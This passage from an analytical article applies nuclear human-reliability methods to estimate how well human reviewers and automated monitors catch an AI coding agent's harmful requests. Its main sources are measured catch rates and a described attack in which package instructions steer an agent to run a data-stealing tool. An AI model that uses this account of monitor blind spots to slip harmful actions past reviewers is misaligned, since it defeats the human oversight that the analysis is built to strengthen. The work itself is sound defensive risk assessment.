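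If the company in the worked case set up its queue that way, with 54 seconds per request, Pₜ would be 0.33. For Pⱼ, the analyst could use 0.1, the value for failing to correct an error in ASEP, the simplified version of THERP. The miss probability would then be 1 − 0.67 × 0.9, or about 0.40. The analyst could also raise Pⱼ to account for automation bias, using either of the odds multipliers from the earlier experiments.

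| Source of the estimate | Pⱼ | Catch rate | Credit | Harmful requests that get through per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEP value with time limit | 0.10 | 60% | 2.5 | 40 |
| The same, with odds of a wrong judgement × 3.6 | 0.29 | 48% | 1.9 | 52 |
| The same, with odds × 5.6 | 0.38 | 41% | 1.7 | 59 |
| Anthropic's testers | measured as a whole | 13.6% | 1.16 | 86 |
| Anthropic's testers, adjusted for a six-hour shift | measured as a whole | about 6% | 1.06 | 94 |

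The multiplier of 5.6 compares wrong advice with right advice, so 3.6 is the better choice for a starting value that assumes no advice. With either multiplier, the table-based estimates are much more favourable than the measurement. They are more favourable still if the agent waits for an answer, as it does in the worked case, because only 10 harmful requests would get through under the ASEP value alone.

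### Why the measured figure is so much worse

The rarity of problems in the coding agent's requests probably explains a large part of the gap. Boring and Gertman give ASEP's basic human error probability as 0.03, so a plant checker would find something wrong in about 3 tasks out of 100. The coding-agent reviewer finds something wrong in 1 request out of 1,000.

Suppose a checker in the signal detection model has a sensitivity of 3 and misses 10% of errors at the plant's rate. At the reviewer's rate, the same person would miss about 45% if they adjusted their criterion ideally, or 34% if they moved it three-quarters as far, as people did when searching pictures for tools. Misleading advice from the agent would multiply the odds of a miss by 3.6, raising those figures to 74% and 65%.

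That leaves 12 to 22 percentage points unexplained. Someone checking a valve usually knows the correct position and only has to compare, while someone checking a command has to work out what it does. The testers also had little to lose. Only that difference gives the company a reason to expect its own reviewer to do better, and nobody has measured by how much.

The measured figure should therefore stand, because the table value needs two large corrections, both based on other tasks, to get anywhere near it.

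The full calculation for the worked case is then short. The catch rate starts at 17%, the testers' rate early in a session, and averages about 6% over a six-hour shift. It needs no further adjustment for time, rarity, automation bias, false alarms or fading skill. About 94 of the year's 100 harmful requests get through:

credit = 1 / 0.94 ≈ 1.06

Review prevents about six harmful actions a year. If it has no other benefit, it saves the company money only when the average harmful action costs more than a sixth of what the company spends on the reviewer each year.

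The two-term formula works better for the engineer who answers an alarm by using a written shutdown procedure. That engineer had a 10% chance of not deciding in time, and SPAR-H's 0.01 is a reasonable probability for a wrong diagnosis. Together they give a miss probability of about 0.11 and a credit of 9.2. If the engineer hadn't been following the agent, Pₜ would rise from 0.10 to 0.37 and the credit would fall to 2.7. Both credits assume that the alarm sounds and that the engineer then carries out the shutdown correctly.

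### Adding a second reviewer

If two people check every request, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it. Their miss probabilities can be multiplied only if the misses are independent, in which case two reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss 1%. But a request that fools one reviewer is likely to fool the other, especially if both read the same explanation on the same screen.

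Under SPAR-H's rule for chains of checkers, the third error in a sequence gets at least moderate dependence and the fourth at least high. If the agent's mistake counts as the first error and the first reviewer's miss as the second, the second reviewer's miss is the third. With moderate dependence, the analyst would set the second reviewer's miss probability to (1 + 6p)/7, where p is the miss probability without dependence.

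| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss probability | Pair's misses if each misses 10% | Credit | Pair's misses if each misses 86.4% | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 1.0% | 100 | 75% | 1.34 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 1.5% | 69 | 75% | 1.33 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 2.3% | 44 | 76% | 1.31 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 5.5% | 18 | 80.5% | 1.24 |
| Complete | 1 | 10% | 10 | 86.4% | 1.16 |

The choice of dependence level changes the credit tenfold for good reviewers but hardly matters for reviewers like Anthropic's testers, because a second person who misses most harmful requests adds little even when fully independent. At the worked case's miss probability of 94%, a pair with moderate dependence would miss 89%, for a credit of 1.12. Adding the second reviewer would stop about five more harmful requests a year and cost the company another salary.

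Dependence can also rise after a second reviewer joins, if each relies on the other to catch anything serious. The formulas raise only the second reviewer's miss probability, so the company should measure the first reviewer's again with both reviewers in place.

### Adding an automated monitor

A person and software seem less likely to make the same mistakes than two people. Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that an AI assistant can make laboratory work safer even if it misses many hazards, because it doesn't get tired or stop noticing familiar dangers. In one example, a person spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%. Multiplying their miss rates, 20% and 30%, gives a 6% chance that both miss a hazard, which is a credit of about 17.

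That multiplication assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. With high dependence, the person would miss 60% of the hazards that the AI missed, so the pair would miss 18% of all hazards and the credit would be 5.6. Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous case and wants benchmarks to measure the overlap, but expects it to be small when the AI acts as an adviser or auditor.

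Anthropic's experiment suggests a larger overlap. The testers approved 110 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or 95%, compared with 86% of all the dangerous commands. The formula for high dependence predicts 93%, and the formula for moderate dependence predicts 88%. Allowing only for sampling error, the true figure is between about 89% and 98%, so high dependence fits best. The commands that were hard for the classifier to catch were probably hard for people too.

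For some attacks the overlap may be complete. Simon Willison (2026), on *Simon Willison's Weblog*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant human approval but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He describes a software package whose instructions tell an agent to fetch model files before running its tests. The tool that fetches them is malicious and steals data. Willison isn't sure how any version of auto mode could stop this, and a person who sees only the routine-looking command would have the same difficulty. He would rather run agents where they have no access to anything they could damage or leak.

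A monitor's catch rate also depends on the test. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, but *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that it blocked the command that caused the harm in only 3.9% of another set of dangerous tasks. Its false-block rate on matched tasks was also 3.9%, so on that set it showed no ability to distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones. The two catch rates would give the same product credits of 9 and 1.04.

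In the same results, a monitor called TS-Guard blocked at least one command in 87% of tasks but blocked the harmful command in only 9% of dangerous tasks. A company that plants errors should therefore count a catch only if the person or software stops the planted action itself.

### How AI risk models treat oversight

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, include oversight explicitly in a Bayesian framework:

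expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure and the level of automation) × average severity

In the framework, if a bad output always does harm once it takes effect, the middle term equals the probability that it takes effect. When every output goes to a reviewer, this is the miss probability. The framework therefore has the same structure as the harm equation used here, and it shows that a company can reduce harm by improving either the AI system or the controls around it.

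Their numerical example shows how much the result depends on the value entered. A lender's AI system handles 1,000 applications a month and fails on 3% of them. Each failure that does harm costs $50,000 on average. With minimal oversight, 85% of failures take effect, for an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% take effect, and the expected loss falls to $225,000. If review costs $100,000 a month, the lender's net gain is $950,000 a month.

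Srivastava and Sah call the example stylised and assume the 85% catch rate rather than measuring it. If the lender's reviewers caught 13.6% of failures, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the loss would be $1,296,000, slightly more than with minimal oversight, which stops 15% of failures. The reviewers would have to catch about 22% to cover their own cost. The example also sends them only the approvals above $10,000. If any failures fell below that threshold, the reviewers would have to catch more than 85% of the failures they saw to catch 85% overall.

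The framework can't derive the missing probabilities from a single disaster either. Srivastava and Sah divide Knight Capital's loss of $440 million by 0.9 times an estimated maximum of $500 million, and conclude that each deployment had a 98% chance of failing. But the formula gives an average over many deployments, and the firm presumably made many that lost nothing. Srivastava and Sah leave empirical testing to future work.

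High catch rates are a common assumption in such models. Radpour's example uses an 80% catch rate for the person, and Chohlas-Wood's simulation of food-benefit payments uses the same rate for flagged errors. Neither figure came from measuring the reviewers in question.

The models also tend to separate the machine's failure from the person's. Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, analyse the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. They estimate the pilots' error probabilities for five tasks and leave the failure probabilities of AI systems to future work. The faulty sensor also corrupted the captain's display, so the same fault made the software act wrongly and made it harder for the crew to see why. An analyst who multiplied the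 probabilities of software failure and crew error as if they were independent would underestimate the risk.

### How nuclear analysts limit credit

Nuclear analysts have several ways to stop a chain of human checks from producing an implausibly low error probability. Boring and Gertman advise keeping human error probabilities above 1 in 100,000. They associate even probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 with exceptionally good performance.

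If a company had three reviewers who each missed 1% of harmful requests, multiplying their miss probabilities would give a combined miss probability of 1 in a million, or a credit of a million. SPAR-H's rule for chains of checkers would give a credit of about 1,300. Even a credit of 1,300 would be hard to defend without a very large test.

ASEP is stricter because its fixed value of 0.1 limits a checker's credit to 10, however skilled the checker is. The fixed value is a simplification, but a limit of 10 is sensible for a company that hasn't tested its reviewers thoroughly.

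Guidance for fires at nuclear plants also lists actions that should get no credit, including those for which the crew has too little time, no procedure or not enough staff. A company could apply the same rule to reviewers. If nobody has written down which requests to reject, or the queue is longer than the staff can read, the analyst should give the reviewers no credit until the company fixes the problem.

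Before a detailed study, analysts often run the risk model with a deliberately pessimistic error probability, such as 0.5, to see whether the human action matters. For AI review, 0.5 may not be pessimistic enough, because it gives a credit of 2, well above the 1.16 from Anthropic's experiment. An analyst who wants a cautious first estimate should set the credit to 1.

### How uncertain the estimates are

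HRA methods usually attach an error factor to each probability. The analyst multiplies the middle estimate by this factor to get the upper bound and divides by it to get the lower bound. In Boring and Gertman's example, a probability of 0.001 with an error factor of 5 has bounds of 0.0002 and 0.005. With the same error factor, a miss probability of 0.1 would have bounds of 0.02 and 0.5, so the credit could be anywhere from 2 to 50.

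In *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026) tried to calculate how much uncertainty comes from limited data. In their three test cases, the 95th percentile of the error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th. Where the data included fewer than three entries for an important condition, the ratio could reach 5 to 10. The results are preliminary because the study used invented data and a simplified version of IDHEAS-ECA.

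Those ranges also hold only if the model suits the task. In the worked case, choosing the wrong kind of task matters more than the uncertainty within them. The testers' measured miss probability of 0.864 is almost nine times ASEP's value and 79 times SPAR-H's unadjusted value, so a range with an error factor of 5 around either table value would not include it.

A mismatch can also make people look worse than they are. THERP gives an error probability of 0.003 to 0.01 per operation for routine, repetitive tasks. Boring and Gertman apply this range to a concert pianist playing the first movement of Mozart's K. 453, which has 3,996 critical keystrokes. It predicts 12 to 40 mistakes per performance, more than a working concert pianist would typically make.

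Simulators let researchers test HRA methods against real crews. The scenarios in the International HRA Empirical Study included a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater, the water supply for the steam generators. These are good tests for a method meant for control rooms, but even a method that predicted every crew's performance correctly would need a separate test on approval queues.

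Analysts can also disagree when they use the same method. ATHEANA, an NRC method that relies on expert judgement, has each expert give a probability independently to try to control this. The experts then explain their reasoning, revise their estimates if necessary and agree on one value. The guidance warns that a dominant person can sway the group.

ATHEANA also gives experts verbal anchors for failure probabilities. "Likely" to fail means about 0.5, and "infrequently" fails means about 0.1. If one expert chose "likely" for the coding-agent reviewer and another chose "infrequently", they would assign credits of 2 and 10. Both credits, and any value between them, would be far too generous if the reviewer performed like Anthropic's testers.

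Some critics object to the whole approach. According to Boring and Gertman, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker thinks the idea of "human error" can mislead. He sees an error as a symptom of problems in people's tools, tasks and workplace, and thinks an investigation should start from the error instead of ending there. A company that writes "the reviewer misses 94%" into a spreadsheet may stop asking why the approval screen hides what a script does.

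The analyst still needs a number, even though the objection is a good reason not to blame the reviewer. Leaving the reviewer out of a risk model sets the credit to 1, and assuming the reviewer catches everything sets the miss probability to 0. The analyst can respect Dekker's point by recording where in the event tree people fail, and by treating the miss probability as a property of the whole arrangement, including the screen, the queue and the agent. Boring and Gertman likewise want every assumption on record and warn against adjusting performance-shaping factors until the result looks right.

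### Setting the credit and knowing when to withdraw it

A company can limit these uncertainties by tying the credit to the evidence it has. Within each limit, it should calculate the credit from the lower 95% confidence limit on the catch rate, not from the observed rate. If a reviewer caught 45 of 60 planted errors, the observed rate of 75% would give a credit of 4, while the lower confidence limit of about 63% would give 2.7.

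The credit also needs an expiry condition, because the arrangement the company tested can change. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues that banks should revisit their checkpoints when agents take on new tasks. It also cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. That cost gives a bank a strong reason to check whether an old test still holds.

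A rising approval rate is another warning sign. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compares earlier and later reviews of AI-written code by each of 400 people who had done at least ten, using 11,429 reviews in total. It reports that approval was higher and scrutiny lower in the later reviews. Approval could also rise because the agents improved or because reviewers learned which work they could trust, so the company should test again after a rise but not take it as proof that reviewers have stopped reading.

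The limits in the table are judgements. The limit of 10 follows ASEP's fixed value. Credit above 10 requires a second safeguard because few companies could run a test large enough to support it with reviewers alone. Each level also requires the evidence for the levels above it, and any event that voids one of those levels voids it too. After such an event, the company gets no credit until it tests again. The worked case stays in the first row because its 1.06 comes from other people's reviewers.

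| Credit | Evidence required | Events that void it |
|---|---|---|
| None | No test of the company's own reviewers, or reviewers who lack the information, competence, time or authority to stop the harm | Not applicable |
| Up to 2 | Planted errors in the live queue, matched harmless requests to measure false calls, and a count of the requests that bypass review | A new model, a heavier workload, a changed approval screen, or an unexplained rise in approvals |
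| Up to 10 | Enough planted errors to support the claimed rate (29 catches out of 29 for a credit of 10), covering subtle errors, late hours and several reviewers, and weighted by the errors the agent really makes | New types of task, many new reviewers, an end to planted errors, or a newly discovered way around review |
| More than 10 | A second safeguard that works differently, and a test by outsiders of how often the same error gets past both | A change to either safeguard, or a real harmful action that gets past both |
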